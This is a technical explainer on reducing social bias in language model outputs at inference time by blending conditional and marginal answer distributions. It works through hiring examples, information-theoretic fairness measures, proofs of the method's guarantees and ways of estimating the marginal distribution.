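# Inference-time debiasing of language models by mixing marginal and conditional output distributions

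## Conditional and marginal distributions, and how bias is measured

Inference-time debiasing techniques reduce social bias in a language model's answers while the model is running, without changing the model itself. One of them applies when a prompt states a *sensitive attribute*, a property such as sex or race on which the answer should not depend. It draws the answer from a weighted blend of the answer probabilities for the stated value and the average of those probabilities over every value the attribute could have had. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the rule in this form in *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, called it UDF-MIX, and tested it on synthetic tables of personal data from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019.

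Language models respond to such attributes, but not always in the expected direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 US occupations that stated sex, race and disability. The models with further training on instructions and human preferences picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, signalled race through names alone. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while the thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had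 five models estimate salaries from matched résumés, and the estimates for the male versions averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher. A remedy designed to help one particular group would correct in the wrong direction for some of these models, whereas averaging over the attribute requires no assumption about which group is disadvantaged.

### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network condenses the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a matrix turns that list into one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, as *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sets out. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

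$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example. Suppose the only possible tokens after "The dog chased" are "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Dividing the logits by a temperature before taking exponentials makes the draw more or less predictable. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86. Temperature zero means always taking the most likely token.

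The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this the autoregressive factorization. With it, one can calculate the probability of any possible answer. Li and colleagues' generator writes a table row as text ("age is 20"), so they could use this factorization to compute the dependence of income on sex from the model's probabilities. With other kinds of generator, they would have had to estimate it numerically.

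### Leaving the model frozen

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside the network. A frozen model is one whose weights stay unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, while rewording the prompt changes only the network's input. Mixing output distributions changes the output probabilities before the program draws a token, and leaves the weights and the user's request unchanged. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, classifies this kind of change as "intra-processing", separate from training and prompt changes.

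The practical case for adjusting output probabilities is mostly that the alternatives take more resources. Training methods require access to the weights, large curated datasets and a lot of computing time, according to *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026), while the effect of prompt instructions varies with the model and the phrasing. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, add that repeatedly rewriting prompts lengthens a conversation and makes it more expensive to run. Methods that adjust probabilities require access to the logits or probabilities, which a user who receives only finished text does not have.

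*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) raises a more basic objection to leaving the weights alone. It covers more than 780 checkpoints saved during training and finds that biases appear very early in pre-training, the first long phase on raw text, and stay broadly stable afterwards. It concludes that effective debiasing has to happen in pre-training. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after the later phase of training and got a rather different picture. The advantage of female candidates grew by 396%, that of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. Some of that growth probably reflects a general increase in responsiveness, since the pre-trained models barely responded to qualifications either, and the weight on qualifications also rose by 235% to 352%. Which account is right matters less for a blend of outputs, because the blend acts on the final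 probabilities wherever the bias came from. But the association stays in the weights and returns whenever someone runs the model without the blend.

### The two distributions

Take a prompt $x$ that describes a job and an applicant's record and calls for a yes or no on whether to interview. The prompt also states the applicant's group $s$, which is either A or B, and the two groups are equally common. The *conditional distribution* $p(y|x,s)$ is the model's probabilities for the answers $y$ when the prompt contains both the task and the attribute. Let the probability of yes be 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The *marginal distribution* $p(y|x)$ averages over the attribute and keeps the rest of the prompt:

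$$p(\text{yes}|x) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

A gap of 40 points is far larger than anything Gao and colleagues measured, but it keeps the arithmetic visible.

The marginal of 0.6 is the same for both groups, but that doesn't make it the right answer for this applicant. It also depends on how common the groups are. If three quarters of applicants belonged to A, the marginal would be 0.7, closer to what A already gets. Obtaining this average from a real model is a separate problem.

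A gap in probabilities can also differ from the gap in decisions. A program that always picks the likelier answer would give every A applicant with this record a yes and every B applicant a no, turning a gap of 0.4 in probability into a gap of 1 in outcomes. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the same program would approve both groups and show no gap. Gao and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so their percentages are differences in the share of yes decisions over 24,024 pairs of profiles. The differences in the underlying probabilities could be larger or smaller.

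### Three measures of distance

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. With only two possible answers, it is the difference between the probabilities they give to either one, here $|0.8 - 0.4| = 0.4$. Each group's conditional distribution is 0.2 from the marginal.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$, by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the answers that $P$ produces:

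$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The divergence is zero only when the distributions coincide, and the order matters: A's distribution is 0.483 bits from B's, but B's is 0.551 bits from A's. Measured from the marginal, the two groups come out as

$$D(A\,\|\,\text{marginal}) = 0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.132$$

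$$D(B\,\|\,\text{marginal}) = 0.4\log_2\tfrac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.117$$

*Mutual information* is how much knowing the attribute tells one about the answer. The usual definition compares the joint probability of attribute and answer with what it would be if the two were independent, as the average of $\log_2 \frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$. Dividing top and bottom by $p(s)$ turns the ratio into $\frac{p(y|s)}{p(y)}$, conditional over marginal, and Li and colleagues use this form to score bias. With the task $x$ held fixed and the average written out,

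$$I = \sum_s p(s) \sum_y p(y|x,s)\log_2\frac{p(y|x,s)}{p(y|x)}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence of one group's distribution from the marginal, so mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how common each group is. Here it is $0.5 \times 0.132 + 0.5 \times 0.117$, or about 0.125 bits. The maximum for two equally common groups is 1 bit, reached when the answer completely determines the group. Because the groups are equally common, the mutual information also equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions for A and B, a symmetric measure that several related papers report instead.

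Small values of mutual information need careful reading, because for small gaps it shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. A 3-point gap around the same average of 0.6 carries about 0.0007 bits. The gap is a thirteenth of the one in the example, and the mutual information is less than a hundredth. Something similar shows up in practice. When Li and colleagues trained a predictor of income on their synthetic census data, one setting of UDF-MIX cut the estimated mutual information with gender from 7.01 to 0.02 on their scale, a fall of over 99%, while the difference in predictions between the sexes fell from 17.29 to 5.99, by about two thirds. (Squaring alone would not produce so wide a split, so estimation error presumably plays a part.)

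### Fairness criteria

Fairness criteria specify which distributions should match, and a divergence measures how much they differ. Three such criteria recur in this literature.

*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives each outcome at the same rate, or equivalently, when the mutual information between group and outcome is zero. Li and colleagues measure departures from parity as total variation, which is 0.4 in the example. Parity is stricter than the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance. As quoted in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), that rule requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The example also fails this rule, because B's rate is 50% of A's.

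*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines *equalized odds*, which takes into account who is actually qualified. Qualified people must get a yes equally often in each group (the same true-positive rate), and so must unqualified people (the same false-positive rate). Suppose that 80% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants are qualified, and that a model accepts exactly those people. The model satisfies equalized odds but violates parity by 0.4. Parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever qualification is correlated with group. If instead all the applicants have the same record, as in the running example, then qualified B applicants get a yes half as often as qualified A applicants, which violates both parity and equalized odds. The acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.4 in both cases, so testing for equalized odds also requires knowing who was qualified, and biased data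 on qualifications will bias the test.

*Counterfactual invariance* concerns single prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds two prompts from the same template and facts, changing only the group, and requires roughly the same distribution of behaviour in response to both. The idea descends from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision fair to an individual if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Unlike the prompt version, this definition uses a causal model, so changing a person's sex can also change other facts about them.

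A model can satisfy either invariance or parity without satisfying the other. The example could include a second job, for which the model's probability of yes is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. If each group splits evenly between the two jobs, both groups get a yes 60% of the time, so parity holds even though the model is biased on every prompt. Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973 are the famous case of invariance without parity. Women had a lower admission rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. A model that used only the department to decide would satisfy invariance but fail parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that Kusner and colleagues' causal version of invariance, in which changing an applicant's sex may also change their choice of department, does imply parity in this example if there are no hidden common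 causes.

In the tables of Li and colleagues, the generator writes the sensitive attributes first and then the features that should not depend on them. There is no separate task in between, so zero mutual information between the two means parity across the whole table. When the model is also given a prompt $x$, using the marginal for both groups makes its output distribution invariant to group *for that prompt*. This gives parity over a population only if the groups' records are similar.

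Invariance is harder to define for longer answers. A good reply about a woman and a good reply about a man will differ in their pronouns, so Demir and colleagues compare conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone rather than exact wording. Answers to the same prompt also vary from run to run, so Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, test whether answers differ more between groups than within one. Sometimes the answer should depend on the group, as with a question about cancer screening. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the group matters to a correct answer, and trained for invariance only where it does not.

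### Stated attributes and added stereotypes

All of these definitions assume that the prompt states the attribute. A model can also assume an attribute that the prompt leaves out, for example by writing "he" about a doctor whose sex nobody mentioned. Lin and colleagues treat these as separate problems. In the first, the output should stay the same when the stated group changes, which is a condition on $p(y|x,s)$. In the second, the model should not favour one group when it guesses the group from a word like "doctor", which is a condition on $p(s|x)$. Mixing conditional and marginal distributions addresses the first problem but not the second, because there is nothing to average over when the prompt gives no sex. A model could treat male and female doctors identically and still assume that every doctor of unspecified sex is a man.

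The usual tests divide the same way. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods of both kinds. Some swap the group named in a sentence and compare the results. Others blank out the subject of a sentence such as "… is a programmer" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". Only scores of the first kind are relevant to the mixing rule.

Real prompts reveal a person's group in more than one way, which makes it hard to separate $s$ from the rest of the prompt. The résumés of Keita and colleagues differed in name, honorific and pronouns, but also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They separated the effects of these two kinds of cue on 300 of the résumés. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested. The name, honorific and pronouns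 had a detectable effect in only four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. If $s$ covers just the name and pronouns, the marginal for such a résumé still contains the effect of the adjectives.

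## The mixing rule and what it guarantees

The mixing rule is a weighted average of the marginal and conditional distributions, taken answer by answer:

$$q(y|x,s) = \lambda\,p(y|x) + (1-\lambda)\,p(y|x,s)$$

The *mixing weight* $\lambda$ is the share that goes to the marginal. At 0 the model's answers stay as they are, and at 1 the stated attribute no longer affects them. In the hiring example the probability of yes is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, with a marginal of 0.6, so a weight of 0.5 gives

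$$q(\text{yes}|x,A) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$$

$$q(\text{yes}|x,B) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

The average is over probabilities; averaging logits would give a different blend.

A program can also apply the rule by drawing the answer from the marginal with probability $\lambda$ and from the conditional distribution otherwise. The marginal is an average over groups, so the program can draw from it by picking a group at random, in proportion to how common it is, and putting that group in the prompt. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the prompt then contains an A applicant's true group three times out of four, because the program uses the conditional distribution half the time and the random pick happens to be A another quarter of the time. The result is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4$, which is 0.7 again.

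### One weight for every group

Suppose $\lambda$ is the same for every group. Write $m$ for the marginal, $p_s$ for the conditional distribution of group $s$, and $q_s$ for its blend. Averaging the blends over the groups gives back the marginal:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,q_s = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)\sum_s p(s)\,p_s = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)m = m$$

The rule therefore moves some yes answers from A to B but keeps the overall rate of yes at 60%.

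The gap between the groups is just as easy to work out, because both blends contain the same $\lambda m$, which cancels:

$$q_A - q_B = (1-\lambda)(p_A - p_B)$$

This holds for every answer and hence for every set of answers, so the total variation between the groups falls to exactly $1-\lambda$ times its old value, here from 0.4 to 0.2. Reducing the gap to 5 points would require $\lambda = 0.875$. The ratio of the two rates does not scale as simply. At $\lambda = 0.5$, B's rate is 71% of A's, which still fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio reaches 80% when $\lambda = 2/3$.

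Mutual information falls at least in proportion to $1-\lambda$. One group's contribution to it is

$$D(q_s\,\|\,m) = \sum_y m(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{q_s(y)}{m(y)}\right), \qquad f(t) = t\log_2 t$$

and the ratio inside $f$ is itself a blend, $\lambda \cdot 1 + (1-\lambda)\,p_s(y)/m(y)$. The curve $f$ is convex: it bends upwards, so its value at a weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Since $f(1) = 0$, the part belonging to $\lambda$ drops out, leaving

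$$D(q_s\,\|\,m) \le (1-\lambda)\,D(p_s\,\|\,m)$$

Averaging over the groups gives $I_q \le (1-\lambda)\,I_p$, where $I_p$ and $I_q$ are the mutual information before and after blending. In the example, the two groups' divergences from the marginal after blending are 0.031 and 0.029 bits, so the mutual information falls from 0.125 to about 0.030 bits, well below the upper bound of 0.062. It shrinks by a factor close to $(1-\lambda)^2$ because, for moderate gaps, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

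Mixing makes the output distribution less close to the original model's. Li and colleagues measure this loss of closeness as the KL divergence from the original distribution to the blend, averaged over the groups. The divergence is $D(0.8\,\|\,0.7) \approx 0.037$ bits for group A and $D(0.4\,\|\,0.5) \approx 0.029$ bits for group B, so the average is about 0.033 bits.

The bound on mutual information also applies to anything computed from the answer. Li and colleagues point to the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, by which nothing computed from an answer can carry more information about the group than the answer does. The inequality also applies to parts of $s$. If $s$ stands for sex and race together, the answer's mutual information with sex alone cannot exceed its mutual information with the pair.

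The guarantee of gradual, predictable improvement applies to sampled answers and can fail for programs that always choose the likelier answer. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the two groups' probabilities of yes are 0.72 and 0.48, so the gap in decisions is still 1, as it was without mixing. Just above $\lambda = 0.5$, both groups are over the threshold and the gap vanishes. The data processing inequality doesn't apply because the decision depends on the probabilities themselves, not on a sampled answer.

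### Different weights for different groups

UDF-MIX lets $\lambda$ depend on the group, so that groups with stronger bias can get more of the marginal. With separate weights $\lambda_s$, the average over groups becomes

$$\bar q = m + \sum_s p(s)(1-\lambda_s)(p_s - m)$$

With equal weights the sum is zero, since the groups' departures from the marginal cancel out. With unequal weights they generally don't, and the overall rate of yes moves. Three choices of weights that all leave a gap of 0.2 illustrate the difference:

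| Weight for A | Weight for B | Yes for A | Yes for B | Overall yes | Mutual information (bits) | KL cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.058 |

Correcting only A takes yeses away from A and gives none to B. Correcting only B gives yeses to B and takes none from A, which doesn't work for an employer with a fixed number of interview slots. Neither is wrong in itself, but someone looking only at the gap, or only at mutual information, could hardly tell which one the weights had produced. In this symmetric example, the one-sided corrections also depart further from the original model for about the same fairness.

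### Why these two distributions

Li and colleagues blend the conditional distribution with the marginal, rather than with, say, a 50–50 split between yes and no, because the marginal is the closest to the original model among all output distributions that carry no information about the attribute (Proposition 4.1). With no fairness constraint, the closest distribution is the original conditional one, since its distance from itself is zero.

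The proof takes a few lines. If the output carries no information about the attribute, every group must get the same distribution, $r$. Splitting $\log\frac{p_s}{r}$ into $\log\frac{p_s}{m} + \log\frac{m}{r}$ and averaging over answers and groups gives

$$\sum_s p(s)\,D(p_s\,\|\,r) = I_p + D(m\,\|\,r)$$

The mutual information $I_p$ depends only on the original model, not on $r$. The other term is zero when $r = m$ and positive otherwise, so the marginal minimizes the KL divergence. The 50–50 split would give $0.125 + 0.029$, or about 0.154 bits, compared with 0.125 for the marginal. The smallest KL divergence that achieves complete independence is therefore $I_p$.

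The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If it is measured from the new distribution to the old, the closest common distribution is a normalised geometric mean, which is what averaging the logits would give. The probability of yes is then 0.62. The proposition therefore relies on both fairness and a particular measure of damage to single out the marginal.

Two earlier results use nearly the same mathematics. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) aim to minimise the mutual information between an attribute and the next token. They show that this amounts to minimising the average divergence of the attribute-conditioned distributions from the model's own, weighted by each group's prior probability. The solution is again a weighted mixture of the groups' distributions. Their method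 approaches this mixture by adjusting some of the network's parameters during generation, whereas the mixing rule computes it directly without changing the network.

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) study predictions of real outcomes. They assume that group membership is independent of a person's hidden background factors, and that the person's record and group together determine those factors. Under these assumptions, the best prediction that ignores group is an average of the optimal prediction for the actual person and the optimal prediction for the same person had they belonged to the other group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Compared with the optimal prediction that uses group, this average increases cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by the mutual information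 between group and outcome given the background factors. It increases squared error by the variance of the group variable times the average squared difference between the two groups' predictions, which would be $0.25 \times 0.4^2 = 0.04$ in the hiring example if the model's probabilities were accurate.

That "if" matters because Zhou and colleagues measure loss against what actually happens, while Li and colleagues measure distance from the model. Full correction is a distance of 0.125 bits whether the model's 0.4 for B applicants comes purely from prejudice or matches the true rate of qualified applicants. In the first case, the correction may well be an improvement. In Zhou and colleagues' average, the counterpart's record can also differ, as in Kusner and colleagues' causal definition of fairness, whereas the marginal averages only over the stated group.

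### Remaining bias and KL cost together

With the two ends in place, Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that blending cannot make the total loss worse, if the total is remaining mutual information plus KL cost:

$$I_q + D(p\,\|\,q) \le I_p$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average over groups of $D(p_s\,\|\,q_s)$. Half of the proof is the inequality $I_q \le (1-\lambda)I_p$. The other half uses convexity again. The negative logarithm also bends upwards, so

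$$D(p_s\,\|\,q_s) \le \lambda\,D(p_s\,\|\,m) + (1-\lambda)\,D(p_s\,\|\,p_s) = \lambda\,D(p_s\,\|\,m)$$

The loss from mixing, averaged over the groups, is at most $\lambda I_p$, and the two bounds add up to $I_p$. In the example, the total is $0.030 + 0.033 = 0.063$ bits, about half of the combined bound of 0.125.

The published proof has a small gap. It treats $\lambda$ as a constant and takes the blend's marginal to be the same as the original model's, but the weight in UDF-MIX varies with the group, which moves the marginal. Fortunately the theorem survives. Applying the identity from the previous proof to the blends gives

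$$\sum_s p(s)\,D(q_s\,\|\,m) = I_q + D(\bar q\,\|\,m)$$

so measuring from the old marginal can only overstate the remaining mutual information. Each group then contributes at most $(1-\lambda_s)D(p_s\,\|\,m)$ to the remaining bias and at most $\lambda_s D(p_s\,\|\,m)$ to the cost, and the weights cancel group by group. The one-sided corrections in the table respect the bound too, with totals of about 0.095 and 0.093.

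This guarantee is weaker than it might seem, because leaving the model unchanged also satisfies it. The unchanged model has 0.125 bits of mutual information and no cost, while the marginal has no mutual information and a cost of 0.125, so the sum equals the limit in both cases. The theorem shows that every blend does at least as well as either extreme on this sum, but it doesn't identify the best weight.

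The sum also gives bias and distortion equal weight, whereas UDF-MIX minimises $I_q + \beta D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the original model. Its experiments used $\beta$ values of 0.1, 1 and 10. Including $\beta$ in the same proof gives a limit of $(1-\lambda+\beta\lambda)I_p$, which exceeds $I_p$ whenever $\beta$ is above 1 and there is any blending. At $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the example's weighted loss is about 0.36 bits, almost three times the loss without blending.

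A smaller weight would still help. For modest gaps, the remaining mutual information is roughly $(1-\lambda)^2 I_p$ and the divergence from the original model is roughly $\lambda^2 I_p$, so the best common weight is near $1/(1+\beta)$. For $\beta = 10$, that weight is about 0.09 and the weighted loss is about 0.114 bits, slightly better than the original model's 0.125.

### Between the two ends

Proposition 4.1 gives the best distribution under complete fairness and the best one under no constraint, but it doesn't establish whether the best compromise lies on the straight line between them. Li and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues to support combining the two linearly. However, Zhou and colleagues' optimality theorem concerns complete fairness, so it supports only that end of the line.

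With only two possible answers, blending restricts the choice of distributions little, because each group's distribution is a single number and any value between 0.6 and 0.8 for A is a blend with some weight. With three answers, blending is more restrictive. Suppose the model can also put an applicant on a waiting list, and that its probabilities for interview, waiting list and rejection are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for B. The waiting list has the same probability for both groups, so every blend leaves it at 0.2. Because a place on the waiting list gives no information about the applicant's group, shifting a little probability there from the other two answers would lower the mutual information, but no blend can do this.

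The improvement is tiny. With both losses counted equally, the best blend has a weight of about 0.47 and a total loss of 0.1940 bits. The best distribution of any kind raises the probability of the waiting list to about 0.214 and has a total loss of 0.1932 bits, less than half a percent lower. The difference is even smaller when the two distributions being mixed are close together, because both losses then behave like squared distances, and a weighted sum of squared distances from two points is smallest on the line between them. So the mixing rule is not exactly optimal, but this seems to matter more for theory than for practice, at least when mutual information and KL divergence are the right measures.

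### Precursors in classification

Research on fair classifiers used random mixing, and found a linear relationship between the mixing probability and error, well before anyone applied these ideas to language models. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) alter a classifier's input data with a method called "Random Repair". With probability $\lambda$, it replaces a person's record with a version from a distribution common to both groups, and otherwise it leaves the record alone. They prove that the total variation between the repaired groups is at most $1-\lambda$. For a given classifier, the error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on fully repaired and untouched data, so it changes linearly with $\lambda$.

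The coin was proposed because an earlier method, which moves every value part of the way towards a common distribution, can fail badly. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10. Moving each score 95% of the way towards the common distribution leaves one group between about 0.03 and 1.03 and the other between about −1.03 and −0.03. The ranges still don't overlap, so anyone who sees a score can tell which group it came from, and the total variation between the groups is still 1. Using the coin with probability 0.95 reduces the total variation to 0.05.

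Moving values part of the way is nevertheless optimal under a different measure. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) study predictions of a number, such as a salary. They measure accuracy by squared error and unfairness by the squared Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the groups' predictions have to move before their distributions coincide. For every permitted level of unfairness, the best predictor is a weighted average of the unconstrained prediction and the best fully fair one. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the fair prediction, unfairness falls to $(1-\lambda)^2$ of its original value, and the loss of accuracy is $\lambda^2$ of the loss under complete fairness. Halving the unfairness therefore takes a weight of about 0.29 and causes only about 9% of that loss. These averages form the whole *Pareto frontier*,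 the set of predictors for which neither accuracy nor fairness can be improved without worsening the other.

This result doesn't carry over to the mixing rule, though a similar guarantee would be desirable. It concerns averages of predicted numbers, not of probability distributions, and its fair predictor matches people by their rank within their own group instead of averaging over groups for the same record. The result is consistent with that of del Barrio and colleagues. In their example, moving the scores 95% of the way removes 99.75% of the unfairness as Chzhen and Schreuder measure it, but leaves the total variation unchanged.

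For equalized odds, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) measures both unfairness and usefulness as mutual information, and proves that reaching the best trade-offs generally requires randomization, with the outcome of the random choice revealed. Mixing at most two deterministic predictors is enough. These need not be the original predictor and its average over groups, so the result supports mixing two predictors in general more than it supports mixing those two.

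Simple changes to outputs have also done well in experiments with classifiers. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that a simple post-processing baseline matched or beat every fairness intervention evaluated, on a variety of datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) instead uses random replacement as a minimum standard. Its benchmark replaces a random subset of a model's predictions with the most common class, and any reasonable method should achieve a better trade-off than that. The mixing rule ought to do so, since the marginal still depends on the applicant's record, but the proofs above don't show this.

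*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) uses the coin toss to equalize one kind of error cost, such as the false-positive rate, between two groups while keeping risk scores calibrated. Calibration means that in each group, for example, 60% of people with a score of 0.6 turn out positive. The algorithm takes the group with the lower cost and, with probability $\alpha$, replaces each person's score with the group's average rate. As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1, the group's cost rises linearly from its original value to the cost of giving everyone the average, so one can solve for the $\alpha$ that makes the two groups' costs equal. The paper proves that no other method that keeps the scores calibrated achieves equal costs with fewer errors.

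Both methods discard information at random, but Pleiss and colleagues discard the individual record and keep the group, while the mixing rule discards the group and keeps the record. The mixing rule also loses calibration within groups wherever the original probabilities were accurate. If 80% of A applicants with this record really are qualified, a blended probability of 0.7 is too low for them.

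Pleiss and colleagues disliked their own solution because it equalizes costs by making predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random who is harmed. They expected most practitioners in medicine or criminal justice to reject that randomness. On data about criminal reoffending, the method wasn't feasible, because matching the false-positive rates would have required predictions worse than predicting the group average. The objection to randomness is weaker for a language model that samples its answers, and stronger where the output used to be deterministic and blending is the only source of randomness. In the example, the model samples, so an A applicant already gets a no one time in five before any blending.

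## How the marginal distribution is obtained

No single run of the model averages over an attribute that the prompt states, so a program has to build the marginal from ordinary runs. It can run the prompt with every possible value, hide the value, insert values at random, or leave out the prompt. None of the results depends on the applicant's stated group, but not all of them estimate $p(y|x)$.

### Every value in turn

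The direct method computes the marginal distribution from its definition. For each value of the attribute, the program edits the prompt to state that value, runs the model and records the probability of each answer. It then takes a weighted average of these probabilities across the values. This method needs a list of values, a weight for each and a way to edit the prompt. Each value takes one run, so two sexes combined with five races take ten. The program needs the applicant's real group only for the conditional distribution.

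Changing a person's sex is an exact edit on a form with a field for it, but in running text an editor has to find every pronoun, honorific and first name. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus to change the sex of people in short biographies, including names inside e-mail addresses. A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged each rewrite, and automatic checks rejected any shorter than 75% or longer than 130% of the original.

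Imperfect edits leave some of the gap between the predictions for a person's two versions. Zhou and colleagues prove that this remaining gap is at most $L\varepsilon$ if every edited record is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one and the prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The bound is reassuring for numerical records but hard to use for text, where a single leftover "her" is a tiny error that might change the answer as much as the stated sex did.

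### Hiding the value

Masking the prompt, by replacing the revealing words with a neutral token, requires only one run and a list of those words. But the result is the model's answer to a different prompt, so it may not equal the average of 0.8 and 0.4. A model that treats unspecified applicants much like members of A might return 0.75. Full correction would then still treat both groups the same, but it would move the output 0.203 bits from the original model instead of the minimum of 0.125.

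Wording that looks neutral to a reader may still bias the model's output. Matton and colleagues trained models to grade solutions to maths problems, with a user's opinion of the solution at the end of each prompt. One opinion, "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct", followed 47.5% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones in the training data. By their theory, it therefore multiplies the odds of "correct" by 19, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.95.

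### Random substitutions

In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) have the model itself edit the prompt, a method called out-of-context prompting. In each round, the model rewrites the prompt to hide the attribute, rewrites it again to insert a value drawn at random with equal probability, and then answers. They usually ran three rounds and took the majority answer. This takes nine model runs, six of which generate a complete rewrite, regardless of how many values the attribute has.

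The rewriting prompts also include "secret" information, such as the correct answer or the model's guess at it, so that the rewritten text stays consistent with that information. Among people who share this information, the method then guarantees the same distribution of predictions for every group. The guarantee requires the model to rewrite the text as it would have read if the person had belonged to the other group. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain both versions of a text.

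Out-of-context prompting reduced the largest gap between groups in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, which covered GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B. The best of six instructions to be fair reduced it in 14, and telling the model to reason step by step reduced it in 13. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed positives and false positives, changed by no more than 0.05 on average and by 0.10 in the worst case.

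With so few draws, the estimate for a single person is noisy. In the hiring example, all three draws pick the same group a quarter of the time, and their average is then 0.8 or 0.4 instead of 0.6. A majority vote also differs slightly from the marginal. If each sampled vote is yes with probability 0.6, the majority of three is yes with probability 0.648.

### Leaving out the prompt

Running the model on an empty or meaningless input, such as "N/A", takes the least compute. Contextual calibration, an older method for correcting a model's preference for certain answers, averages the model's outputs on three such inputs, and a program can reuse the result for every later prompt. However, replacing the whole prompt removes the job and the applicant's record as well as the applicant's group.

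Suppose that the model says yes to an empty prompt 30% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, every applicant for every job gets a yes with probability 0.3, including the best qualified and the completely unqualified. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the example's applicants get

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.35$$

The gap is 0.2, the same as with the correct marginal, so a test of the gap alone would miss the mistake. But the overall rate of yes has fallen from 0.6 to 0.45. Mixing in a constant also preserves the order of applicants at every weight below 1, so if bias has put a weaker A applicant above a stronger B applicant, the A applicant stays ahead.

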